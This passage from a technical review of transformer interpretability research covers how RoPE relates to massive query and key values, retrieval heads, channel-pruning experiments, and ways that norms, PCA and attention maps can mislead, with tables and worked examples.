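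These results don't separate the effects of speed and size, because the query weights in all three models also tend to be larger for slower channels. Chiang and Yogatama did not mask random channels for comparison or repeat the masking in other heads. They also did not test the 64 channels between the two ends.

### Separating speed from weight size

In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Cengizhan Bayram adds these controls and tests speed and weight size separately. The task hides a random five-character passphrase in a long passage from a book and asks for it at the end. Recall is the share of texts for which the model reproduces the passphrase exactly. A head counts as a retrieval head if its highest attention weight at the start of the answer falls on the passphrase sentence in more than 10% of texts.

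OLMo-2 had 87 retrieval heads among its 1,024. Switching them all off reduced recall from 1.00 to zero, while switching off 87 other randomly chosen heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 58 retrieval heads reduced recall to 0.58.

Zeroing 16 channels in a single head changed nothing, since one head has too little influence on a task that the model otherwise solves perfectly. Bayram therefore zeroed channels in the 30 highest-scoring retrieval heads at once. OLMo-2 gave these results on 200 texts of 4,096 tokens, with the passphrase halfway through:

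| 16 channels zeroed in each of 30 heads | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Slowest | 0.885 |
| Fastest | 1.00 |
| Largest query weights | 1.00 |
| Smallest query weights | 0.985 |
| Random | 1.00 |
| Slowest, but in other heads of the same layers | 1.00 |

Without its slowest channels, the model failed on 23 texts, all of which it solved without its fastest channels. Two repetitions with different random seeds gave recalls of 0.860 and 0.910 without the slowest channels. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.9%, from 2.17 to 2.19, so the damage was largely specific to retrieval.

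Recall fell much further when more channels were zeroed:

| Channels zeroed per head | Recall without the slowest | Recall without random channels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

On average, 64 randomly chosen channels also include 16 of the slowest 32, which may explain part of the fall to 0.375.

The slowest channels are unlikely to encode long-range position, although Bayram interprets the slow channels this way. OLMo-2 uses a RoPE base of 500,000, so the pairs that make up its 32 slowest channels turn by at most about 6 degrees over the roughly 2,000 tokens between the passphrase and the question. Such channels are better suited to matching content, or to holding the constant that separates an attention sink from ordinary tokens.

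The effect was much stronger in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing the 16 slowest channels in 30 heads reduced average recall over three seeds to 0.31, while zeroing the fastest, random or largest-weight channels left it close to 1. This is better evidence than the OLMo-2 result that weight size doesn't identify the channels retrieval needs, because in OLMo-2 zeroing even the slowest 16 channels caused a drop of only 11.5 points. But the damage in Qwen2.5 was less specific to retrieval. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by about 10%, and zeroing the same channels in other heads lowered recall to 0.92.

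Weight size also does not identify the retrieval heads themselves. Retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads in OLMo-2 and smaller ones in Qwen2.5, with no significant difference in Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. Models with a larger RoPE base, which slows the rotation of most channel pairs, did not have fewer retrieval heads. Llama 2, with a base of 10,000, had 42, and the three models with larger bases had between 47 and 87.

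### Missed effects and disputed heads

Thirty heads are a different share of the retrieval heads in each model, and this share strongly affects the result. Bayram varied it in two models while zeroing the 16 slowest channels per head:

| Model | Share of retrieval heads changed | Fall in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 0.045 |
| | 50% | 0.585 |
| | 100% | 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 0.005 |
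| | 62% | 0.225 |
| | 100% | 0.69 |

Testing only 30 heads would have made it seem that Mistral does not need its slow channels. It could also hide an effect of weight size in OLMo-2, where 30 heads were about 36% of the retrieval heads. The paper reports no similar series for the channels with the largest weights.

Changing half of the retrieval heads in each model reduced recall in all five models tested, by 0.125 in OLMo-2, 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.585 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.195 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.14 in Mistral. The Mistral result has a serious problem, though, because zeroing the slow channels in Mistral's other heads reduced recall to zero. The heads classed as unimportant therefore mattered more than the supposed retrieval heads.

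The likely cause is the method used to find retrieval heads. A stricter method supplies the correct answer and measures how much attention the answer's tokens give to the passphrase. Only about a quarter of the heads that one method selected were also selected by the other in Qwen2.5-7B, and about half in Mistral.

When heads were chosen by the stricter method, zeroing slow channels in half of them reduced recall to zero in both models, while zeroing the same channels in other heads left recall at 1.00 in Mistral and 0.94 in Qwen2.5. The importance of slow channels therefore does not depend on the method, but the two methods' lists of retrieval heads overlap so weakly that any single list is doubtful. Results also varied between runs of the first method. Zeroing slow channels in Mistral's other heads gave a recall of zero in one run and 0.585 in another. Bayram acknowledges that the size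 of the effect is therefore a poor basis for comparing models.

Longer texts may make slow channels more important, but the evidence is weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, recall without the 16 slowest channels was 0.28 at 4,096 tokens and 0.22 at 8,192, with the same 30 heads. There was only one run at the longer length, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Why disrupting every head gives a different result

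These findings seem to conflict with those of Jin and colleagues, who found that passkey retrieval collapsed when they overwrote the largest query and key components in every head. Zeroing the 16 channels with the largest query weights in 30 heads did almost no harm on a very similar task.

However, weight size and activation size are different measurements. A query channel's value is the dot product of one row of W_Q and the token's vector. Bayram measures the row by adding the absolute values of its weights. Suppose a token's vector is (10, 1, −1). A row of (1, 0, 0) has a total weight of 1 and produces a query value of 10, while a row of (0, 2, 2) has a total weight of 4 and produces 0. If most tokens share the large first component, the first row produces a massive value despite its small weights.

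This measure also omits features of the study's two main models. Qwen2.5 adds a learned bias to its queries and keys, and OLMo-2 normalises both with a learned gain, as Qwen3 does. Either the bias or the gain can enlarge a channel without changing its row of W_Q. The measure ignores the keys as well. In *VAR-Q*'s results for image and video models, row size identified fewer than half of the largest key outliers. The channels with the largest weights in this study may therefore have included few of the massive ones.

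The experiments also differ in scope. One involved thirty heads, 3% of OLMo-2's total, while Jin and colleagues changed every head. A model needs more than its retrieval heads to answer a passkey question, because it must also process the instruction and format its answer. Widespread damage to attention sinks could disrupt any of these steps. Bayram's controls show that OLMo-2 can still retrieve after losing 87 random heads entirely, but not that it could tolerate a smaller disturbance in every head.

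The two results would fit together if the largest activations in retrieval heads were mostly in the slow channels that these heads need, but the channels they need may be slower than the ones with the largest activations. In the five models that Oka and colleagues examined, the channel pair with the largest activations turned by 0.7 to 3.0 radians on average over the training length. In OLMo-2, that range would correspond to roughly pairs 35 to 42 of 64, assuming a training length of 4,096 tokens. Losing only the 32 slowest channels, which belong to pairs 48 to 63, reduced recall to 0.175. This comparison is only an estimate, since retrieval heads could differ from the average and OLMo-2 from the other models.

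Settling the question requires an experiment that varies activation size and speed independently within the same retrieval heads. The two explanations predict different results:

| | Slow pairs | Fast pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Large activations | Recall falls under either explanation | Recall falls only if size matters |
| Small activations | Recall falls only if speed matters | Recall hardly changes |

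None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment. Fast-rotating channel pairs with large activations are rare outside positional heads, so the most practical test is to compare slow pairs that have large activations with slow pairs that have small ones. The test would have to cover most of the retrieval heads, or it could miss a real effect.

### Pruning by activation size

Methods that shrink a model by removing channels offer an indirect test. Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, select rotary pairs by the size of their activations. They run the model on about 33,000 tokens of web text and give each pair the score

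E_j = (sum of its squared query components) + (sum of its squared key components)

They then delete the pairs with the lowest scores, separately for each layer and key head. Both channels of a pair must be deleted together because the rotation mixes them. Half the sum of the deleted scores is an upper limit on the resulting error in the query-key products. This limit again comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so a pair with a high score could still contribute little.

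Activation size was a useful guide to which channel pairs to keep. In Llama-3.2-3B, halving the cache raised perplexity from 13.4 to 16.0 when the researchers kept the pairs that scored highest on activation size, and to 26.1 when they kept random pairs. Both results follow brief retraining on about one million tokens. A criterion based on attention scores did worse than activation size, with a perplexity of 17.9.

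Tenison and colleagues did not compare their criterion with keeping the slowest pairs, and they did not break down the retained pairs by speed. If large pairs are mostly slow in this model too, selecting by size would also keep mostly slow pairs.

The losses on long texts were concentrated in retrieval. LongBench includes a task in which the model has to identify the passage that a summary describes:

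| Share of the cache kept | Average over 16 LongBench tasks | Passage retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.0 | 75.0 |
| 87.5% | 42.1 | 63.5 |
| 75% | 38.9 | 58.5 |
| 50% | 26.5 | 5.8 |

The results in *RACE* do not establish that retrieval needs the small pairs it deletes, because the method also compresses the value vectors, which carry the retrieved information. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting half of the pairs while keeping the values intact left perplexity unchanged at about 11. Halving the values as well raised it to 13.5. *RACE* does not report the separate effects of these two changes on passage retrieval.

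PALU, an earlier compression method, also did badly on passage retrieval, even though it deletes no rotary pairs. It stores keys in compressed form and reconstructs them before applying RoPE. With half the cache, Llama-3.2-3B scored 9.0 with PALU, nearly as low as with *RACE*. We therefore can't attribute the collapse to the loss of small pairs.

### Pruning by speed and distance

*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses rotation speed, not size, to choose which contributions to remove from the attention score. Each channel pair contributes as usual up to the distance at which it completes one turn, and contributes nothing beyond that distance.

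Nearby tokens keep the contributions of all pairs, while distant tokens keep only those of slow pairs. With Qwen3-8B's standard frequencies, a key 10,000 tokens back loses the contributions of the 35 fastest of the 64 pairs. The efficient version that the researchers used for most tests removes slightly less, because it applies one cutoff to each group of 16 channels.

They applied this to five existing models without retraining and tested the models on six types of task from HELMET, a set of long-context tests. The table gives averages over texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The recall tasks require finding specific information in the text.

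| Model | All tasks, original | All tasks, pruned | Recall, original | Recall, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral3-3B | 39.1 | 39.7 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.7 | 40.0 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 38.2 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.1 | 56.3 | 79.1 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 35.2 | 84.9 | 75.5 |

In four of the models, removing the contributions of fast pairs for distant tokens improved recall. This result agrees with the finding that retrieval heads hardly need their fastest channels, and extends it to all heads and much longer texts. It also fits the theory of Wu and colleagues that fast pairs add noise to long-range comparisons.

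In heads that mainly attend to the previous token, Du and colleagues found that the cutoff also removed false peaks of attention at larger distances, where fast pairs partly realign. On Qwen3-8B with texts of 32,000 tokens, the best cutoff was slightly less than one turn. Much shorter cutoffs made the model worse, so pairs are useful during their first turn.

Models can also learn with this cutoff from the start. The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter model on sequences of 2,048 tokens, with and without the cutoff. At that length, validation loss was almost the same, 2.897 with the cutoff and 2.901 without. At 4,096 tokens, the loss was 2.95 with the cutoff and 3.56 without.

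Llama 3.1 is a clear exception. Du and colleagues examined one failure in a text of 32,000 tokens with the target sentence near the middle. In the original model, a head in layer 16 attended strongly to this sentence because of a pair with a wavelength of about 571 tokens, which is pair 22 by the frequency formula. This pair makes about 28 turns between the target and the end of the text, and *WavePrune* removes its contribution after the first turn.

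Such a pair seems unable to support retrieval at arbitrary distances, because with the same query and key vectors, moving the target by about 285 tokens would reverse the sign of its contribution. Chance alignment in this example is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the researchers saw similar patterns in other heads and recall fell by more than nine points overall. Longer cutoffs, pruning only the fastest pairs or only some layers, and further training all failed to restore the original performance.

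Earlier masking experiments could easily have missed this dependence. If Chiang and Yogatama ordered the channels by speed, as they say they did, the 32 fastest belong to pairs 0 to 15. Masking them would then have left pair 22 intact. Bayram zeroed only the 16 fastest channels and did not run that test on Llama 3.1. Retrieval in this model may need some medium-speed pairs as well as the slow ones.

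## Whether rotary encoding causes the concentration

Retrieval depends on slow pairs, but this does not explain why training makes some of them so large. Jin and colleagues conclude that RoPE is the cause. They also note that RoPE has no trainable parameters, so it can't create massive values by itself. Their claim is therefore that training a model with RoPE leads W_Q and W_K to produce queries and keys in which a few channels have far larger values than the rest.

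The claim that RoPE causes the concentration relies on four observations. Models with RoPE have the pattern, and models without it do not. The pattern appears in queries and keys, which RoPE rotates, but not in values. It has two mirrored halves, like RoPE's pairs, and it is already present before rotation. None comes from an experiment that adds or removes RoPE while keeping everything else the same.

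### Differences between the surveyed models

The survey compares finished models from different developers. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, which lack the stripes, came out between 2019 and 2022, while nearly all the RoPE models are from 2023 or later. The newer models were trained on far more text. Most of them normalise the residual stream differently, and many have no learned biases in their queries and keys, unlike GPT-2 and OPT. Any of these differences could affect the size of individual channels.

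GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX are the closest match. EleutherAI trained both on the Pile, but only GPT-NeoX uses RoPE and has stripes. However, GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters, while the largest GPT-Neo has 2.7 billion. Jamba also lacks stripes even though it dates from 2024, which suggests that age alone does not explain their absence. But Jamba's recurrent layers give it another source of information about word order.

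The contrast with value vectors has another possible explanation. A constant that all keys share after rotation cancels in the softmax, so it can grow without changing the head's output. A constant shared by all values is added to the output, because the attention weights sum to one. Training is therefore more likely to limit large constants in values than in keys, with or without RoPE.

García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters that rotate the values together with the keys. The models could help to separate these explanations. If rotation attracts large components, the value vectors should develop stripes too.

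### Concentration that a heat map can miss

A model without RoPE could have the same concentration without showing any stripes. Its score is a plain dot product, which does not change if the same rotation of the whole d-dimensional space acts on both vectors:

(Uq) · (Uk) = q · k,  for every orthogonal matrix U

W_Q and W_K could absorb any such U without changing the model's behavior, so the channels of such a head are arbitrary axes. Suppose all keys in a head with 128 channels share a component of length 100. That component could lie entirely in one channel, making it massive, or be spread evenly, adding about 8.8 to each channel and producing no stripe. GPT-2 may be an example of such spreading, since its attention sink relies on a steady component in the queries but its heat maps show no stripes.

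RoPE removes most of the freedom to rotate queries and keys without changing attention scores. Only rotations within a pair of channels leave every score unchanged, because mixing channels from pairs with different speeds would change how scores vary with distance. All heads share the same speeds, so if they favor the same one, their large values appear in the same channels throughout the layer.

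The two halves mirror each other because nothing in the architecture favors aligning a large vector with one channel of a pair over the other. Turning the query and key by the same angle within a pair leaves the attention score unchanged. If all directions are equally likely, each channel is the larger one in half of the heads, and the smaller channel is at least half as large as the other in 41% of them. Both channels would therefore stand out across the 32 heads of a layer in Llama-2-7B.

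The stripes are therefore good evidence that RoPE determines where large values appear, but not that queries and keys would be less concentrated without it. A fairer comparison would use a measure that does not depend on the axes, such as the share of the keys' total squared length along their strongest direction.

The optimiser also complicates the question. Adam, the usual choice for language models, adjusts each weight's step size separately, so it can favour certain axes even when the architecture does not.

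### Evidence that training creates the pattern

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern of massive values before and after rotation, and they infer from this that the values form gradually in training. The finding supports the view that W_Q and W_K produce the massive values, but examining a finished model cannot show whether the values grew gradually.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* compares Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after training by measuring each pair's energy, the average of |q_j|² |k_j|². With random initial weights, energy was nearly the same at all frequencies. After training, most of it was in a restricted range of low frequencies. This measure exaggerates differences in length, since a pair twice as long in both queries and keys has 16 times the energy, but the concentration was still absent before training.

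*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oka and colleagues found that the band of large pairs emerges early in pretraining, and that the base and training length together determine its location. This is stronger evidence for RoPE's influence than the survey, because the base is a RoPE setting. But like the stripes, it concerns where the large values appear, not whether they would exist without RoPE.

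Other learned parts of a model can also make channels large. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces outlier channels to the normalisation just before the first attention layer, which multiplies each channel by a learned factor. Changing the factors for the outlier channels reduced the number of outliers in later outputs. These outlier channels are in the attention layer's input rather than its queries and keys, but if an input channel is large at every token, W_Q and W_K can turn it into a large constant in every query and key.

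Normalising queries and keys can also concentrate large values in the same channels across heads. In common implementations, as *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes, all heads in a layer share one learned gain per channel, so a single large gain enlarges the same channel in every head. In models that use this normalisation, such as Qwen3, alignment across heads is therefore weaker evidence that RoPE causes the concentration than it is in Llama 2.

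### A toy head trained with and without RoPE

Chiang and Yogatama ran a controlled test with a single attention head. The head had to learn 1,000 triples of query, key and value vectors. In each trial, it received 128 of the key-value pairs and had to retrieve the value matching a given query. One version applied RoPE to the keys, at positions up to 2,048, and the other did not.

With RoPE, the fastest channels ended up smaller in both queries and keys. Removing them hardly affected the loss, while removing the slowest channels greatly increased it. The version without RoPE showed neither effect. Since the two versions differed only in RoPE, these results are direct evidence that RoPE can change the relative sizes of channels during training.

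The result fits their argument that fast pairs are unreliable at varying distances. Suppose the right key is equally likely to be at any of L positions. Even if the head learns the best possible phase, a pair's average contribution is at most this fraction of its maximum:

|sin(θ_jL/2)| / (θ_jL/2)

For L = 2,048, 128 channels and a base of 10,000, this gives:

| Pair | Radians per token | Best average contribution, as a share of the maximum |
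|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 32 | 0.01 | 7% |
| 48 | 0.001 | 83% |
| 63 | 0.00012 | Nearly 100% |

On average, a large fast pair adds almost nothing except noise, so training can reduce the loss by shrinking it. The slow pairs then have to provide most of the difference in attention score between the right key and the wrong ones.

This mechanism explains why the fast pairs are small better than it explains massive values. In a Llama 2 head, 36 of the 128 channels belong to pairs that never complete a turn during training. If those 36 were all the same size and the other 92 were zero, each would be only 3.6 times the head's average, below the threshold of five. Massive values therefore also require large differences among the slow channels, and the toy experiment does not explain why those would arise.

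The toy head also lacks many important features of a language model. It learns its queries and keys directly instead of computing them from a residual stream, and a single head can't show alignment across heads. Its task rewards matching a particular query to a particular key, whereas much of a massive value is often the same for every token.

### Removing RoPE after pretraining

If a model needs RoPE only while it learns, removing RoPE later could show how much of the concentration depends on it. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduced DroPE, a method that removes the rotation from every layer of a pretrained model and then briefly continues training at the original text length. DroPE is meant to make the model work on longer texts, where unfamiliar rotation angles would otherwise disrupt it.

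They first trained a model with about 500 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and varied when they removed RoPE:

| RoPE removed | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training (NoPE) | 23.77 |
| Halfway through | 22.42 |
| After seven eighths of training | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

The model needed only the last eighth of training to adapt almost completely to the removal of RoPE, but it was clearly worse when trained without RoPE from the start. Gelberg and colleagues attribute this to how slowly a NoPE model learns to use position. If all tokens in a text are identical, every NoPE head spreads its attention evenly, and the gradients for W_Q and W_K are exactly zero. Token vectors are nearly identical when training begins, so even on ordinary text, attention is nearly even and these gradients are small. RoPE makes attention uneven from the start.

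RoPE therefore affects the training of W_Q and W_K from the first steps, as the causal claim requires. But the researchers measured this advantage for heads that attend to the current or previous token. Such heads mainly use fast pairs, so the measurement does not explain why slow pairs become massive.

DroPE also worked on existing models. On texts eight times the training length, a SmolLM model with 360 million parameters found a hidden number in 52.2% of cases with DroPE and 12.2% with YaRN. DroPE's advantage on the full LongBench suite was much smaller, at 13.8 against 13.1. The researchers also continued training Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens, at most 1% of the original amount. On three long-text tasks, the DroPE version averaged 26.1, while the best method that kept RoPE scored 21.9. The methods that kept RoPE did not receive the additional training.

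### Massive values in Llama 2 after DroPE

In 2026, an independent researcher applied the five-times rule to the original Llama-2-7B and its DroPE version. The counts cover all 1,024 heads, before any rotation, and are averages over ten texts:

| Vectors | With RoPE | After DroPE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,475 | 901 | −39% |
| Keys | 1,497 | 1,332 | −11% |
| Values | 174 | 177 | +1.5% |

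The number of massive channels per head fell from 1.4 to 0.9 in queries and from 1.5 to 1.3 in keys. Value vectors also have channels that meet the threshold, but far fewer. The counts varied little from text to text, so the choice of texts does not explain the fall in queries.

The fall is consistent with RoPE sustaining part of the concentration, but the DroPE version also had 20 billion more tokens of training, which could have changed the counts by itself. To rule this out, the comparison would need a control in which Llama 2 is trained further on the same data with RoPE still in place.

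Most of the massive channels also remained after RoPE was removed, including 89% of those in keys. They could be left over from the original training or have a function that does not require rotation, such as maintaining an attention sink. Training a model without RoPE from the beginning could help distinguish these possibilities.

The researcher then disrupted both versions in the manner of Jin and colleagues, replacing one large channel per head with the mean. Accuracy changed as follows:

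| Task | Questions | With RoPE | After DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey retrieval | 20 | 100% → 0% | 60% → 60% |
| IMDB | 100 | 44% → 5% | 30% → 15% |
| Cities | 200 | 89.5% → 57.5% | 79% → 88.5% |
| Sports | 100 | 60% → 52% | 73% → 67% |

The passkey result comes from only 20 prompts. A score of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate between about 36% and 81%, so the disruption could have had a sizeable effect that the test did not detect. Without RoPE, the score was also much lower before any disruption, at 60% instead of 100%.

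The other tasks only weakly support a distinction between contextual and parametric knowledge. Both versions scored below chance on IMDB before the disruption, which suggests that they often failed to give a valid answer. On Cities, the RoPE version lost 81% of its margin over guessing, so its factual recall also fell sharply.

In another test, setting all channels that met the five-times rule to zero raised perplexity from 1.30 to 1,508 with RoPE and from 1.49 to 22.7 after DroPE. The text was extremely predictable, since a starting perplexity of 1.30 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 77%. The model may have seen the passages in training or been able to copy repeated phrases.

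The percentage increases in perplexity differ by a factor of 82, but this overstates the contrast because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. The loss rose by 7.1 with RoPE and by 2.7 after DroPE, a factor of 2.6. The test also removed about a quarter fewer channels from the DroPE version, because fewer of that version's channels met the threshold. Removing channels still harmed the RoPE version more, but these results come from a single model and cannot establish how much of the difference is due to RoPE.

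### Language models trained from scratch

The most direct test would be to train two language models that differ only in whether they use RoPE and then compare their queries and keys. Gelberg and colleagues trained one such pair, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained others, including a model with 430 million parameters whose loss was 2.692 with RoPE and 2.740 without positional encoding. Both groups compared the models' performance, which does not show how large the individual channels become.

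Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, did compare sizes, but between RoPE and a variant of it called PoPE. In RoPE, the content of a query and key affects both the length and the phase of each pair. PoPE lets content affect only the length, so each term of the score becomes

μ_q μ_k cos(θΔ + δ)

where μ_q and μ_k are positive numbers computed from the query and key, and δ is a learned constant. PoPE also gives every channel its own frequency, which doubles the number of frequencies.

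The researchers trained both versions on the same web text, each with 124 million parameters. The RoPE model had large values at only a few frequencies. In the PoPE model, large values were more widely spread, and every layer except the first had some at the fastest frequencies. Changing how a model encodes position can therefore change where large values appear, even with the same data and training settings.

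Both models rotate their queries and keys, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of rotation. PoPE also changes how the lengths are computed, by passing each component through softplus, a function that turns zero into 0.69 and never gives a negative result. Components near zero therefore still have a noticeable length, which could make the sizes look more even.

Karypis and colleagues changed only the frequencies. Their method, LeRoPE, starts with ordinary RoPE and lets training adjust the frequency of each channel pair, using the same frequencies in all layers and heads. In models from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, one pair came to dominate the average effect of distance on the attention score. In comparable models with fixed frequencies, several pairs shared this role, each contributing much less.

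The dominant pair's wavelength was about 2.2 times the training length, so it made a little less than half a turn over a full training text. The ratio stayed the same when the training texts were two and four times as long. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* derives an optimum of half a turn over the range of the dependencies, which is close to this result if the dependencies span the whole text. This result suggests that concentration increases when a pair that rotates at the most useful speed is available. But Karypis and colleagues measured average contributions to the score, so their result does not show how many channels would meet the five-times rule.

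Experiments with numerical errors show that queries and keys can grow extremely large without RoPE. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models with deliberate rounding faults. The largest singular value of W_Q, which measures how much the matrix can stretch its input, grew far beyond its normal range, and training eventually collapsed. This happened in plain GPT-2 and in models with RoPE. Adding RoPE to one design delayed the collapse from 1,400–1,900 steps to more than 13,000.

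Training also collapsed when the researchers replaced Adam with SGD, an optimiser that does not adjust the step size for each weight. Normalising the queries and keys prevented collapse even though the rounding faults continued. These results show that runaway growth requires neither RoPE nor Adam. They do not show what causes massive values in healthy models, because they concern a failure of training and a large singular value can spread over many channels.

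Comparisons of models with and without query-key normalisation do not answer that question either. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) makes such comparisons at sizes from 190 million to 7 billion parameters, but it judges the models by their loss. Normalisation also does not rule out massive values, since Qwen3-8B normalises its keys and they still have them.

Hybrid models may offer the best available test, because they contain attention with and without RoPE in the same network. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) describes models in which half the heads in a layer use RoPE and half use NoPE. All heads in such a layer share the same input, training data and optimiser. If only the RoPE heads had concentrated queries and keys, by a measure that does not depend on the axes, most alternative explanations would no longer apply.

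Even in this comparison, the two kinds of head could differ in more than rotation, since they can specialise in different functions. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) reports that NoPE layers in a hybrid can get relative position information from the local or recurrent layers before them. The comparison would therefore test the effect of rotating queries and keys, not of having positional information at all.

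## What this means for interpreting attention

Massive values complicate any attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its attention, whether or not RoPE causes them. A channel whose value barely changes from token to token can make up most of a key's magnitude without affecting which token the head attends to most, yet many common methods mainly measure such channels.

### A two-channel example

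Take a head with two channels that do not rotate, and a text of four tokens. The first channel is large and nearly the same in every key, while the second is small and varies. The query is (5, 2), with the division by √d already included:

| Token | Key | Large channel adds | Small channel adds | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10.0, 1) | 50.0 | 2 | 52.0 | 18% |
| B | (10.1, −1) | 50.5 | −2 | 48.5 | 0.5% |
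| C | (9.9, 2) | 49.5 | 4 | 53.5 | 81% |
| D | (10.0, −2) | 50.0 | −4 | 46.0 | Under 0.1% |

The large channel supplies more than 90% of every score, but its contributions differ by at most 1 from token to token, while the small channel's differ by up to 8. Token C gets the highest score even though the large channel contributes less to its score than to any other token's.

Now subtract each channel's average contribution over the four tokens, which is 50 for the large channel and 0 for the small one:

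| Token | Large channel | Small channel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| C | −0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Every score has fallen by exactly 50, so the attention weights are unchanged, but it is now obvious which channel determines them.

The same subtraction works with RoPE if one computes each rotary pair's contribution after rotation and averages it over all the keys the query can attend to. A pair that only separates an attention sink from the other tokens still varies after the subtraction, so it helps to repeat the calculation without the sink.

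### Norms, similarity and principal components

Ranking channels by norm puts them in the wrong order in this example. Over the four keys, the large channel has an L2 norm of 20 and the small one 3.2. Ranking them by the standard deviation of their contributions across keys works better, and puts the small channel first by a factor of about nine. Even this ranking can mislead when two channels vary in opposite directions and cancel each other.

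Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The keys of C and D have a cosine of 0.92, although C gets the most attention and D the least. Subtracting the average key from both changes the cosine to almost −1.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of correction to a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that seemed to attend to places that did not belong. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. They then subtracted the average query from each country's query and the average key from each city's key. The cosine between a country's query and a city's key averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and +0.01 for foreign cities. Without the subtraction, a component shared by all the queries or all the keys could have obscured this contrast.

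A constant in the queries, unlike one in the keys, does not cancel in the softmax, so centred queries cannot reproduce the head's actual attention. They are still useful for comparing how different queries score the same keys.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which vectors vary most. It usually subtracts the mean first, and the first component for the four keys then lies along the small channel. Without that step, the first component lies almost exactly along the large channel and accounts for 98% of the keys' total squared length.

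Subtracting a single mean does not help if a researcher pools queries and keys, because the pooled mean lies between the two centres and the distance between them still counts as variation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in heads of Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits or vehicles. The first component only separated keys from queries, and the categories appeared in the second and third.

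Rotation also complicates PCA because it spreads a steady component in a fast-rotating pair around a circle, so PCA on rotated keys may mostly show token positions. Luger and colleagues warn more generally that a high-variance direction can have no effect on the attention score if the queries have no component in that direction.

### What an attention map can hide

A bright cell in an attention map may reflect the head's preference for a certain distance between tokens. The simplest test is to keep the positions and change the words, as in the random-token test in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. If the bright cells remain, the head is not responding to the relevance of the words.

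Models also tend to attend more to the beginning and end of a long input, regardless of content. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) estimates this bias from the prompt and corrects for it, but the correction is not enough to sort documents by attention in a single pass.

Attention sinks can receive most of the attention in a map. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) measured how much translated words attend to each source token in NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. For 1,000 English sentences and four African languages, 83–91% of the attention went to tokens without content, mainly the marker at the end of the sentence. They set the weights on these tokens to zero and rescaled the others to add up to one.

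The filter raised their measure of how evenly attention was spread from 36.7% to 70.7%. This is expected, because removing the highest peak makes almost any distribution more even. They also report that the filter revealed a larger difference between running the model on the correct translation so far and letting it continue from its own output. The difference grew from 8.0 to 16.9 points, but as a share of the score with the correct translation, it rose only from 22% to 24%.

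The filter is sound, and it applies equally to language models with RoPE. Because of how the softmax works, the filtered weights are exactly those the head would have had without the sink. But if a head puts 99% of its attention on the sink, its filtered map would look normal despite being based on the remaining 1%, so a filtered map should always be reported with the sink's share of attention.

Sinks that look alike can also have different functions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that suppress a head's output from positions that hold information for other tokens to share, and notes that there has been no practical way to tell them apart.

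A head may also respond to information at a position that has little to do with the token there. In one of Luger and colleagues' examples, 87% of the attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell to 8%, as expected if the head responds to mismatches between places.

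Averaging over heads can hide such effects. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of attention when the model went on to use it and 1.2% when the model complied. These are averages over all heads, so a few heads could have differed greatly between the two outcomes.

### Why a collapse after zeroing proves little

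Setting a large channel to zero to find out what it does can also disable an attention sink, as in the calculation for Gemma 7B's apostrophe head. The two-channel example shows why this matters if we change its query to (−0.5, 2) and add a sink with a key of (0, 0). The large channel then lowers the scores of A, B, C and D by about 5 each, and the sink gets 70% of the attention.

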